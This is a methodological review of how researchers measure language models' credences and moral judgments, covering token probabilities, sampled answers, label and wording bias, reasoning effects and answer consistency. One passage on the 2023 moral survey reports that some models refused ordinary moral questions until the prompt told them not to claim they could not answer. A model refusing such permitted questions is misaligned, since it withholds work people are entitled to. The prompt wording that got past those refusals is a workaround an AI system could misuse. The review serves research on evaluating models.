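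Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, compared reading token probabilities with sampling repeated answers. The models they tested answered a moral questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. For two small OpenAI models, they computed the spread of the ratings from token probabilities and also estimated it from 50 answers per question at each of three temperatures. The results agreed well. Even with only ten repetitions, sampling took 30,000 requests per model in the main study, whereas reading the probabilities would have taken 3,000. But sampling works with any model, and it allows free wording and reasoning before the answer.

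### The moral survey of 2023

The most influential use of sampling on moral questions is the survey in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 28 models short scenarios with two possible actions each. One action was clearly better in 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as stopping for a pedestrian, while neither was clearly better in 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, such as one where a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Language models helped write both sets, and the researchers reviewed them. Human annotators also checked the low-ambiguity set and removed the scenarios they found unclear.

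Scherrer and colleagues define the *action likelihood* as the total probability of all replies that choose an action, which is the sum over wordings with an action in place of a view. Because models are sensitive to how a question is put, they then averaged over six forms of each question. There were three styles (choose A or B, repeat the preferred action, compare the two actions), each with the actions in both orders. If *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>6</sub> are the forms of scenario *x*, the *marginal action likelihood* of action *a* is

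$$P(a) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} P(a \mid z_k(x))$$

The researchers chose to weight the forms equally, and different weights could give a different result. For each form, they collected ten replies per high-ambiguity scenario and five per low-ambiguity one, at a temperature of 1, and used rules to sort the replies into actions. Some models refused a small set of questions until the prompt included an instruction not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. The researchers dropped invalid replies and recorded 0.5 if a form produced no valid ones, which keeps the average computable but makes a refusal look like an even split.

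They measured uncertainty by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{a} P(a)\log_2 P(a)$$

which for two actions is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it splits evenly. An 80–20 split gives about 0.7. A marginal likelihood of 0.5 can arise in two ways, though. One model might split evenly under every form. Another might always choose the first action under three forms and always the second under the other three. Both have an entropy of 1, but only the first model is uncertain in the ordinary sense, and the second is reacting to the form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also computed the average entropy within each form (1 for the first model, 0 for the second) and a consistency score that compares the forms with one another (1 for the first model, 0 for the second). The total entropy equals the average entropy within forms plus 1 minus the consistency score. In the moral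 realism example, with 0.667 in one order and 0.5 in the other, the total is 0.980 and the within-form average is 0.959. Nearly all the uncertainty would remain if the order had no effect.

In the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the commonsense action. The exceptions were mainly very small models, which differed on the two measures. Three small OpenAI models were fairly certain under any given form of the question but changed their answers between forms. Small models from Google and BigScience were consistent across forms but uncertain under all of them. In some scenarios, often about games or sport, at least seven models strongly favoured the worse action, such as taking a shortcut in a marathon.

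In the high-ambiguity scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected. The seven exceptions, which included GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had an average entropy of about 0.7. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between the choices of any two. All four gave refusing to assist the mother's suicide a likelihood of at least 75 percent. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had produced both the certainty and the agreement, but they did not test this.

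These findings are out of date, since all 28 models date from 2023 or before. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios to 22 mostly newer models, using the same six forms and ten replies per form. In 19 of the models, the median likelihood of the action that broke a moral rule was below 0.5, and newer releases from most developers tended to fall below 0.25. So the uncertainty typical of models in 2023 has largely given way to a preference for following the rule. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, used the same scenarios but read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly. They summed the probabilities of each letter's variants, normalised the totals, and averaged the results over both orders of the options.

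All these figures describe choices between actions, so a model that refuses to assist in 80 percent of runs need not have a credence of 0.8 that refusing is right.

### Pulls towards a word, a label or a position

Averaging over both orders is not a complete remedy, because the option labels also influence the answer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found that labels matter more than order. Models tend to favour particular option letters, such as "A", whatever text stands beside them, while their preference for a position in the list is weaker and less regular. The paper's correction estimates the model's preference for each label, divides each option's probability by the matching preference, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model's built-in preference is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and it gives A 0.75 on some question, the correction lowers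 A to 0.667.

Bias is harder to correct when the labels are "Yes" and "No", because those words have meanings. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates three things that coincide in a "Yes" answer: the word itself, its place in the list of options, and affirming what the question proposed. He gave ten recent models 20 moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials, and asked both whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it. He then replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral labels and varied which label stood for which verdict.

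On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91. A pull towards the word "no" contributed −0.70 and a pull towards the option listed last contributed −0.21, although the estimate rests on fewer usable answers than Huang had planned. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming. It tended to say it approved when asked if it approved, and that it opposed when asked if it opposed. Reversing the order of "Yes" and "No" cannot reveal this pull, because "Yes" affirms in either position. For moral realism, a fuller design would ask about both the claim and its denial, list the options in both orders, and assign the neutral labels both ways, for a total of eight prompts.

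The bias matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang models the probability of a choice as

$$p_{\pm} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

where *θ* is the model's leaning on a scale from −1 to 1, *m* is the pull of the wording, and *s* is larger for a less decisive model. Take *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.3. An undecided model (*θ* = 0) chooses the first action with a probability of 0.66 under one wording and 0.34 under the other. With a leaning of 0.9, the figures are 0.98 and 0.91. A contested philosophical question, if it leaves the model near the middle, is where a single yes-or-no reading is least trustworthy.

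Averages can also hide instability. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, and used the probabilities of "1" and "2" to rank seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order of the violations changed the ranking, whether a ranking was possible, or which choices formed a cycle that made ranking impossible. After averaging over orders and scenarios, four of the five models had neat and nearly identical rankings, but these matched none of the rankings from the separate sets that were averaged. This instability is a good reason to publish 0.667 and 0.5 alongside their average of 0.583.

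Huang's remedy was to drop the answer codes and have the models state their decisions in free text. Models from two different families then classified each reply. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of replies, and they agreed on 99.3 percent of the classifications. A researcher could do the same with philosophical positions, but would have to return to sampling. *Look at the Text* (2024) supports this approach for multiple-choice tests, arguing that post-trained models are more robust than their first-token probabilities suggest.

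### Reasoning and post-training

Token probabilities work best for a model that answers immediately, but current models often reason first, which tends to push the probability of the final "Yes" close to 0 or 1. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that the token probabilities around the phrase "answer is" were higher and more concentrated after written reasoning. In the study by Wang, Zhang and Choi, even a short explanation before scoring a text cut the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1.

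The uncertainty can be recovered by averaging over *M* separate pieces of reasoning, *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r<sub>M</sub>*:

$$P(\text{yes}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{yes} \mid r_i)$$

If 70 percent of the runs end with a probability of 0.99 for "Yes" and the rest with 0.01, the average is 0.696. Counting the "Yes" answers would give almost the same result, so access to the token probabilities adds little.

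Most researchers instead switch reasoning off, as Wasson and colleagues did, which means they measure a configuration that many users never use. It is unclear how much this matters. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they switched reasoning on, but in Huang's trials, substantial reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's overall bias by 0.70 and roughly halved Luna's tendency to affirm. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses normalised "Yes" and "No" probabilities for models that don't reason and written probabilities for those that do. This is practical, but a difference between the two groups could come from the method of measurement.

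Post-training can also push probabilities towards the extremes. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why models may be well calibrated before post-training. Pre-training rewards predicting text accurately, so if a model is regularly too confident in one kind of answer, lowering that confidence would improve its predictions, and training should easily make that correction. In their tests on questions with known answers, base models that answered briefly were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned first were not.

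Kadavath and colleagues found that recomputing their post-trained models' probabilities at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the models' calibration on three tests. This turns 0.95 into 0.76 and 0.99 into 0.86. But they could tell that 2.5 was suitable only because the tests had answer keys. Anyone who applies the same temperature to a present-day model's 0.95 for moral realism assumes that the distortion is the same for a different model and a different kind of question.

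## How far stated and token-level probabilities agree

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.75 in atheism and always picks the option it considers more likely when it has to choose. If a researcher asks "Is atheism true? Answer Yes or No", the model answers "Yes" every time, so the token-level probability of "Yes" is close to 1. If the researcher asks how likely atheism is, the model writes "75%". The two figures differ by about 25 points, but both are correct, because the token-level probability measures how often the model answers "Yes" and the stated probability measures its confidence in atheism.

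### Choosing an answer and being confident in it

A model could follow other policies. It might answer "Yes" in proportion to its credence, in which case the token-level probability would also be 0.75. One formula covers both policies and everything between them. If *c* is the credence, then

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{1-P(\text{Yes})} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{\beta}$$

where *β* measures how decisive the model is. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, use a slightly more general version, with an extra term that lets the tipping point differ from 0.5. The table shows the probability of "Yes" for three credences.

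| Credence | *β* = 1 | *β* = 3 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

A researcher who finds a token-level probability of 0.96 therefore cannot infer the model's credence without knowing *β*. The credence could be 0.96 if the model answers in proportion to its credence, or 0.75 if it answers more decisively.

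The probabilities keep the same order as the credences, whatever the value of *β*. For example, a model with a higher credence in atheism than in dualism (the view that the mind is not physical) will give "Yes" a higher probability for atheism. So if both methods reflect the same credences, they should agree about which claims are likelier, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers. Even the order is hard to recover for a very decisive model, because credences of 0.75 and 0.95 both produce probabilities above 0.999, and small effects of wording can easily outweigh the remaining difference.

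### The same answers under different prompts

Most direct comparisons use questions with known answers, so researchers can check both the stated and token-level probabilities against the truth. Kim and Kang recomputed the token-level probabilities of fixed answers after different opening texts, and also asked their five models to state how likely each answer was to be right.

The text before the answer changed which method looked better. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 70 percent of the time. For token-level probabilities, the figure was 57 percent when the answer followed the bare question and 76 percent when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The two methods' calibration errors differed by 30 points on average after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed that difference by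 29 points. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the switch reversed which method was better calibrated.

The gap between stated and token-level probabilities also depends on the prompt. On average, the models stated 91 percent for their right answers and 81 percent for their wrong ones, so their overall average lies between the two. That overall average is 66 to 76 points above the average token-level probability after the bare question, but only 8 to 18 points above the average after the original prompt.

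Most of the change came from the instructions, not the request for a probability. When Kim and Kang added only an instruction to give a short answer, the stated probabilities went from 15 points ahead to 2 points behind at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The full prompt, which also asked for a probability, put them 5 or 6 points behind. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that leaving out the request for a confidence figure made no significant difference to the token-level measurements of post-trained models.

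The same paper tested whether telling models to match their stated confidence to their token-level probabilities would bring the two closer together. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the instruction did not significantly change the average stated confidence or its correlation with the token-level probabilities, although changing the tone of the prompt did raise stated confidence. The instruction should have helped if these models could consult their own output probabilities. It is more likely that small models produce their stated probabilities as separate estimates, although larger models might do better.

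The stated probability also shifts with an answer's wording and supposed source, so it isn't a fixed standard for judging the token-level probability. On trivia questions, Kim and Kang found that models stated a probability 11 points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for an accepted alternative form. The models favoured a right answer over another model's plausible wrong one by less than 6 points. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that chat models are more confident in an answer of their own than in the same answer attributed to the user.

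### Different measurements under one name

Earlier studies disagree about which method is better, partly because they measured different things. Kim and Kang examined twelve studies that compare a model's stated confidence with a figure based on its probabilities. In one of these, Tian and colleagues used a "label probability" that is a sampling frequency, the share of ten sampled replies that gave the answer. Xiong and colleagues also used agreement among sampled answers. Kadavath and colleagues used the probability of "True" after a proposed answer, Kumar and colleagues used the probabilities of the option letters, and Tao and colleagues used a score for all the words of the reply.

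The prompts also differed. Of the fifteen such measures in the twelve studies, nine came from prompts that did not ask the model how confident it was, and six came from prompts that did. Tian and colleagues concluded that stated probabilities were better calibrated. Ni and colleagues concluded that token-level probabilities were better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues concluded that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence. These conclusions do not necessarily conflict, since each concerns a different pair of measurements. Kim and Kang chose the twelve studies by a targeted search, so the counts show that practice varies but not how common each practice is.

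Stated probabilities tend to be higher than token-level probabilities on factual questions. A review by Steyvers and Peters, cited by Petridis and colleagues, describes a persistent gap between the two and finds stated probabilities less reliable and more overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token-level confidence on the same items. The failures were worst where a model had low accuracy and spread its first-token probabilities over many options but still stated high confidence.

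The difference need not run in the same direction on philosophical questions. The probability of a free-text factual answer is split among its possible wordings, which lowers the token-level probability of each one, whereas a yes-or-no question concentrates the probability on two words. A decisive model that states moderate confidence in atheism would have a token-level probability above its stated one, as in the opening example.

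### How the two figures respond to evidence

Two methods that disagree about levels might still agree about how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They measured a model's probability for each option before and after showing it evidence, such as scores from a program that checks answers, and fitted the equation

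$$\log q_1 = \alpha\,(\log q_0 + \log b) + k$$

where *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> are an option's probabilities before and after, *b* is the weight of the evidence for that option, and *k* is a constant. When *α* is 1, the model follows Bayes's rule. A larger value means that it ends up more confident than the rule allows, and a smaller value that it ends up less so.

On 191 of the problems, Llama-3.3-70B showed similar trends under both methods, but the token-level results were noisier. On 30 problems, GPT-5.2 had a median *α* of about 1.06 with stated probabilities and 0.80 with token-level ones. If two options start out equally likely and the evidence favours one by four to one, Bayes's rule gives that option 80 percent, while an *α* of 1.06 gives it 81 percent and an *α* of 0.80 gives it 75 percent.

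That difference is modest, and Farmer and colleagues found a difference about as large between prompts. In a separate analysis, rewording the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's median *α* from 0.84 to 0.54. But *α* summarises how a method responds to evidence over many options, so two methods could have the same *α* and still disagree about which answer is likelier on a given problem. The result is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities themselves agree.

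Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the quality of the evidence and measured stated probability, token-level probability and sampling frequency. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions, with or without a supporting passage. When the passage was sound and relevant, all three measures rose. On the science questions, for example, GPT-4o's average stated probability rose from 92.5 to 98.6 percent, and its accuracy from 73 to 91.5 percent.

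The measures responded differently to other kinds of passage. Passages that reached the right answer by luck, through a guess or a vague memory, slightly raised the token-level probabilities and sampling frequency but had no significant effect on the stated probabilities. Irrelevant passages lowered the stated and token-level probabilities but not the sampling frequency. Passages that contradicted the correct answer significantly lowered only GPT-4o's stated probability.

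The most informative test used pairs of passages that both contained the right answer but differed in how trustworthy they were. One passage might come from a reputable source and the other from an anonymous post, or one might report a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation. Stated probabilities (*p* = 0.015) and sampling frequencies (*p* = 0.038) were significantly higher with the more trustworthy passage, but token-level probabilities were not.

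The formula with *β* does not easily explain this, because a higher credence should raise the probability of choosing an answer unless that probability is already near 1. A plausible explanation is that the model is likely to copy an answer that appears in the passage, whether the source is a journal or a stranger, so the token-level probability depends little on the source's reliability. Similarly, a summary of an argument for theism might make "theism" a more likely next word without raising the model's credence in theism.

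Although the stated probabilities were better in some respects, they rose while accuracy fell with the more authoritative or more detailed passages. The models may have learned that people sound surer when they cite a good source. Kim and colleagues tested only two models, both now old.

### Stating a chance and simulating an outcome

The gap is wider when researchers compare what a model says about a chance event with how it continues a text about one. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked twelve open models multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a fair die is to land on 2, and called the reply the model's stated answer. They also gave the models an unfinished text, which said that a die with six equally likely faces "is cast" and broke off at "The die lands on face". They called the model's next-token probabilities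 its revealed belief.

If the model's next-token probabilities matched the chances in the text, each number from 1 to 6 would have a probability of one sixth. Models that stated one sixth as the answer still put far too much probability on 1. The researchers also used coins, choices between lettered options and choices between words such as "left" and "right", in more than 500 settings per model, and found biases towards particular outcomes there too.

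The term "revealed belief" overstates what the unfinished text measures. A person asked to make up the result of a die roll may say "four" more often than "one" while knowing that the faces are equally likely. Similarly, a language model can predict which number a writer would put next without treating that number as a likelier result. The experiment does show that the probability a model gives a continuation is not automatically its estimate of how likely the described event is. The same caution applies to completing "Moral realism is" with "true" or "false", since the probabilities partly reflect how people write about moral realism.

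### The missing comparison in philosophy

No published study appears to have compared stated and token-level probabilities for the same model on the same philosophical claims. On consciousness, for instance, Kaiser and Enderby measured the probability of "Yes" in open models, while Anthropic reported figures its Claude models stated in interviews.

Research on moral questions has the same gap. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses the probabilities of the numbers on a seven-point scale to measure models' views on 78 moral dilemmas, but its main measure does not include stated confidence. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records stated confidence in 31 responses to trolley-type dilemmas. Every response contained a numerical rating, although some set out the arguments without choosing an action. A high rating without a choice is hard to interpret because it is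 unclear what the model is confident about.

The closest evidence comes from *My Answer is C* (2024), which used questions from American public opinion surveys and found that the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the option the model chose in its written reply. It compared the choices but not the model's confidence in them. One reason for the mismatch, described in *Survey Response Generation* (2025), is that the reply may begin with words such as "My answer is", so the first token is not yet an answer. Freedman and Toni's *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) applied several techniques to claims whose truth is undetermined. It aimed to check the results against the rules of probability, not to see how closely the techniques agreed.

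The missing experiment would take little compute. A researcher could write 60 philosophical claims, each specific enough to have one meaning, and put them to an open model with reasoning switched off. Collecting 20 stated probabilities per claim would take 1,200 short replies, and the eight-prompt design described earlier would need 480 token-level readings. Both methods should use the same opening text, given what Kim and Kang found.

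If both methods reflect the same credences, a graph of token-level probabilities against stated ones should show a rising curve, probably steep in the middle and flat at the ends. No upward trend would suggest that the methods measure different things. Pairs of claims that the methods rank in opposite orders would be the most informative, because a tendency to push token-level probabilities toward 0 or 1 could not by itself reverse the ranking. For example, a model might state 70 percent for atheism and 40 percent for dualism but give "Yes" a higher probability for dualism than for atheism.

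Noise in either method would make the agreement look weaker than it is. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two methods' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{stated}}\,R_{\text{token}}}}$$

If the observed correlation is 0.6 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation corrected for measurement error is about 0.8. The researcher should run the same analysis on 60 factual claims the model is unsure about, because otherwise a low correlation in philosophy might only reflect a general weakness of the methods.

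### Keeling and Street's three claims

Even perfect agreement would leave open whether either method measures a credence. Keeling and Street defend three claims about this. The first is that when scientists say a model is 75 percent confident of something, they generally mean it literally. Scientists attribute confidence in claims about films and chemistry, not only about which word comes next, so they cannot merely be describing next-word probabilities. Many of them also want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, not just to produce useful, well-calibrated numbers, and they recognise that a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating someone who is.

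Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven. They set aside what models say about themselves, since training on human text would lead a model to talk about its confidence whether or not it had credences. A better argument is that credences might best explain abilities such as finding a way through an environment described in text. Researchers can also train a separate program that takes a model's internal activity as it processes a statement and predicts, better than chance, whether the statement is true. But learned patterns in language might explain the abilities, and information about truth inside a model need not be a degree of belief.

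The third claim is that current techniques may fail to track credences even if models have them. Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because sampling makes each report partly random. They accept that the distribution of answers over many runs could be informative with suitable settings, but say that nobody has explained what would guarantee this. They have a more fundamental objection to token-level probabilities, which is that a credence is an attitude to a proposition, while the model assigns probabilities to words. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies the same obstacle to defining a model's credences.

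Comparing the two requires a rule for converting the probabilities of words into a credence. The obvious rule, normalising the total probabilities of "Yes", "No" and their variants, discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the question. If a model gives "Yes" 70 percent and "probably" 12 percent, there is no obvious way to combine how likely each word is with how much confidence it expresses. The result would also depend on which of several equivalent questions the researcher asked.

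### Testing the third claim

The experiments support Keeling and Street most clearly on token-level probabilities taken at face value. Kim and Kang showed that instructions can change even how these probabilities rank a fixed set of answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the probabilities did not change with the reliability of a source, though a credence should.

The objection to stated probabilities is weaker, because averaging over repeated runs removes most of the effect of chance. Systematic effects such as the prompt's tone are more worrying.

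Some of the variation between runs may also reflect differences in reasoning rather than noise. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then collected five stated probabilities after each round of reasoning. Differences in the reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A run that focuses on the problem of evil may give a lower probability for theism than one that focuses on the origin of the universe, and each probability may accurately reflect that run's reasoning. Keeling and Street assume that any credence a model has would be stored in its parameters, in which case a researcher should average over the runs. But if each run can form its own credence, the average may not match the credence in any run.

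Disagreement between the methods is not enough to prove the third claim, because a stated probability and a probability of choosing "Yes" can differ and both be right, as the atheism example shows. We lack an independent way to tell which figure is the credence.

### Credence as the best explanation of behaviour

One reply comes from *interpretationism*, the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it rationally holds them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a credence is the number that best explains the system's whole pattern of behaviour, rather than a hidden quantity that the elicitation methods might miss altogether. Each method gives imperfect evidence about that number.

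Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turned this idea into two tests and applied them to medical diagnosis. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to make a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the diagnosis, the decision should give no further clue to whether the patient is ill. The model should also choose actions suited to a sick patient more often as the stated probability rises. The decisions did give further clues, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

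Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number could account for many kinds of answer. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including a stated probability, ratings, bets and decisions with specified costs. They then inferred one hidden credence per case from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others.

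For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Using two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other outputs combined. It predicted weak models' behavior much less well.

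Strong models almost always chose one action when their credence was below a certain threshold and the other when it was above. The model that is 75 percent confident of atheism and always says "Yes" fits this pattern. This suggests that, as models improve, their stated probabilities may become more informative about their degrees of confidence, while the probabilities of their choices become less informative. Smolin and Wilder did not measure token-level probabilities, so this is an inference from the decisions they sampled.

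These results weaken the third claim for strong models if one accepts the interpretationist view. Keeling and Street do not think this view captures what scientists mean by a credence, which they take to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. A number inferred from behaviour may be only a convenient summary. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that models have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, whose work *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) discusses, also ask for more than a single report, proposing that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and actually used.

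We cannot check the accuracy of a model's credence in moral realism. The first test by Yamin and colleagues cannot be applied to it either, because that test requires known outcomes, in their case who turned out to be ill. Their second test requires only the stated probabilities and the decisions. Smolin and Wilder's method also works without known answers, because it predicts some of a model's outputs from others. The harder problem is finding decisions that depend on a philosophical claim.

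The claim that insects are sentient would be a good candidate. A researcher could ask a model how likely it is, and ask in separate conversations whether a farm should pay for a less painful way of killing insects. The prompt would say how much worse it is to ignore sentient insects than to spend the money needlessly. If it is *r* times worse, the farm should pay when the probability of sentience is above

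$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

This gives a threshold of 20 percent when *r* is 4 and 33 percent when *r* is 2. A model that states 25 percent should recommend paying in the first case but not the second. A model that recommends paying at every threshold might have a higher credence than it states, or it might give insects more weight than the prompt specifies. Asking it to apply the thresholds directly, with no costs and no farm, would help separate these explanations.

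## Repeating and rewording the question

Suppose a model's stated credence that humans have free will is 65 percent. In a new conversation with the same prompt, it is 70 percent. It falls to 55 percent when a researcher rewords the claim as "Human beings possess free will", then rises to 90 percent when the researcher defines free will as the ability to act on one's own reasons without being forced.

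The move from 65 to 70 is due to chance, because nothing in the prompt changed. The fall to 55 looks like an effect of wording but could also be chance, and separating the two would require repeated runs of both wordings. The rise to 90 may not be an inconsistency, because the definition replaced a disputed claim with a much less disputed one. Many philosophers who deny free will in a stronger sense would agree that people can act on their own reasons.

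### Asking the same question again

Psychologists call the agreement between repeated administrations of a test *test-retest reliability*. In people, mood, fatigue and memory affect it. For language models, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists random sampling, tiny differences in computer arithmetic, and unannounced model updates as sources of variation. It suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, the equivalent is 5 points either side, which takes about 35 runs if the answers have a standard deviation of 15 points.

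The most direct test on philosophical questions is Balani and Panda's August 2026 experiment. They collected 30 answers from a Gemini model to each of twelve questions, which fall into three groups of four. Their instability score for a question is 1 minus the average similarity of its 30 answers.

| Group | Mean instability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own experience | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
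| Philosophy | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Verifiable answers | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

The philosophy questions covered free will, moral realism, the purpose of the universe, and whether people invent or discover mathematics. Their scores were lower than those for questions about the model's own experience (*p* = 0.007). However, only the questions about experience followed an instruction for the model to attend to its own processing, so either the instruction or the subject could explain the difference.

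The evidence for a gap between philosophy and verifiable questions is weaker. When each question counts as one observation, the *p*-value is 0.057, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. More answers to the same questions would help little, because the main weakness is that each group has only four questions. The paper's own figures also show a slight overlap between groups, with the code-checking question at 0.187 and free will at 0.181, although Balani and Panda conclude that the three groups did not overlap.

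A low score also doesn't show that the model took the same side each time. "Free will exists because our choices come from our own reasons" and "Free will does not exist because our choices come from prior causes" share most of their words, so a program that converts sentences into vectors may rate them as similar. If 15 of the 30 answers affirmed free will and 15 denied it, with a similarity of 1 between answers on the same side and 0.9 between answers on opposite sides, the instability would be 0.052. That is lower than the calculus question's score, even though the answers are evenly split. Balani and Panda acknowledge that their measure does not reliably separate a paraphrase from a change of stance. Their procedure had already labelled each philosophical answer as affirming, denying, uncertain or "depends", so counting those labels would better show whether the model changed sides.

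Research on practical decisions does count how often a model picks each side. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations, and asked each model ten times. In 82 percent of the dilemmas, the median model chose the same option at least nine times. The 25 physicians who answered the same questions were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option.

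The models' answers were no less consistent on cases where the physicians disagreed. The average correlation between model inconsistency and physician disagreement was −0.005. A model may therefore give the same answer 30 times to a philosophical question on which experts are evenly divided. Consistency within one version of a model also doesn't mean that the next version will give the same answers. When Chandak and colleagues reran the test in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least as consistent as GPT-5.2 had been, but its majority recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 cases.

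### Rewording with the meaning held fixed

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to remove or measure random variation in the answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, removed most of it by having 13 models always pick the most probable next token. They used factual and mathematical questions with known answers. One model wrote paraphrases, and automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of wordings and judged 92 to 98 percent of them equivalent, depending on the question set.

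Rewording the questions usually changed overall accuracy by less than 5 points, but individual answers changed much more. On one set, a small Qwen model scored 16.9 percent both with the original wordings and with the majority result across wordings. The two results differed on 23 percent of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. In the worst case, the smallest model was right under some wordings and wrong under others on nearly 48 percent of questions. Larger models were more consistent, although GPT-4.1's original result still differed from its majority result on 3 to 14 percent of questions. A credence in moral realism is an answer to one question, so changes caused by rewording would not cancel out as they can in an average over many questions.

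Chandak and colleagues instead measured how often answers varied by chance. They reworded the ethically important phrases in each case, in some versions changing nearly every word, and gave the results to three leading models. The models departed from their usual choice in 3 percent of runs with an unchanged prompt and in fewer than 9 percent with paraphrases, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate rose sharply when the researchers reversed the meaning, for instance by having the patient prefer the other treatment, which shows that the models were responding to the content of the phrases rather than ignoring them.

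*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) covers the widest range of changes. Four models judged who was at fault in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Surface edit, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
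| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Free advice instead of a set list of verdicts | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effects of surface edits stay largely within the noise, but their comparison slightly understates those effects. The 8.3 percent noise figure counts every case in which any of three runs differed from the others, whereas the 7.5 percent figure for surface edits compares a single new answer with the majority of those runs. If one run in three differed in each such case, only about 3 percent of individual runs went against the majority. Surface edits therefore probably have a small effect.

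The answer-format figures in the last three rows come from 100 posts with equal numbers of each main verdict. The full collection contains far more of the most stable verdict, that the other person was at fault. These rows therefore probably show more instability than the full collection would, and it is uncertain how the answer-format effects compare in size with the point-of-view effect. Changing the point of view also changes more than the wording. A reader may reasonably trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending their own conduct, so the retold story can support a different verdict even if it contains the same events.

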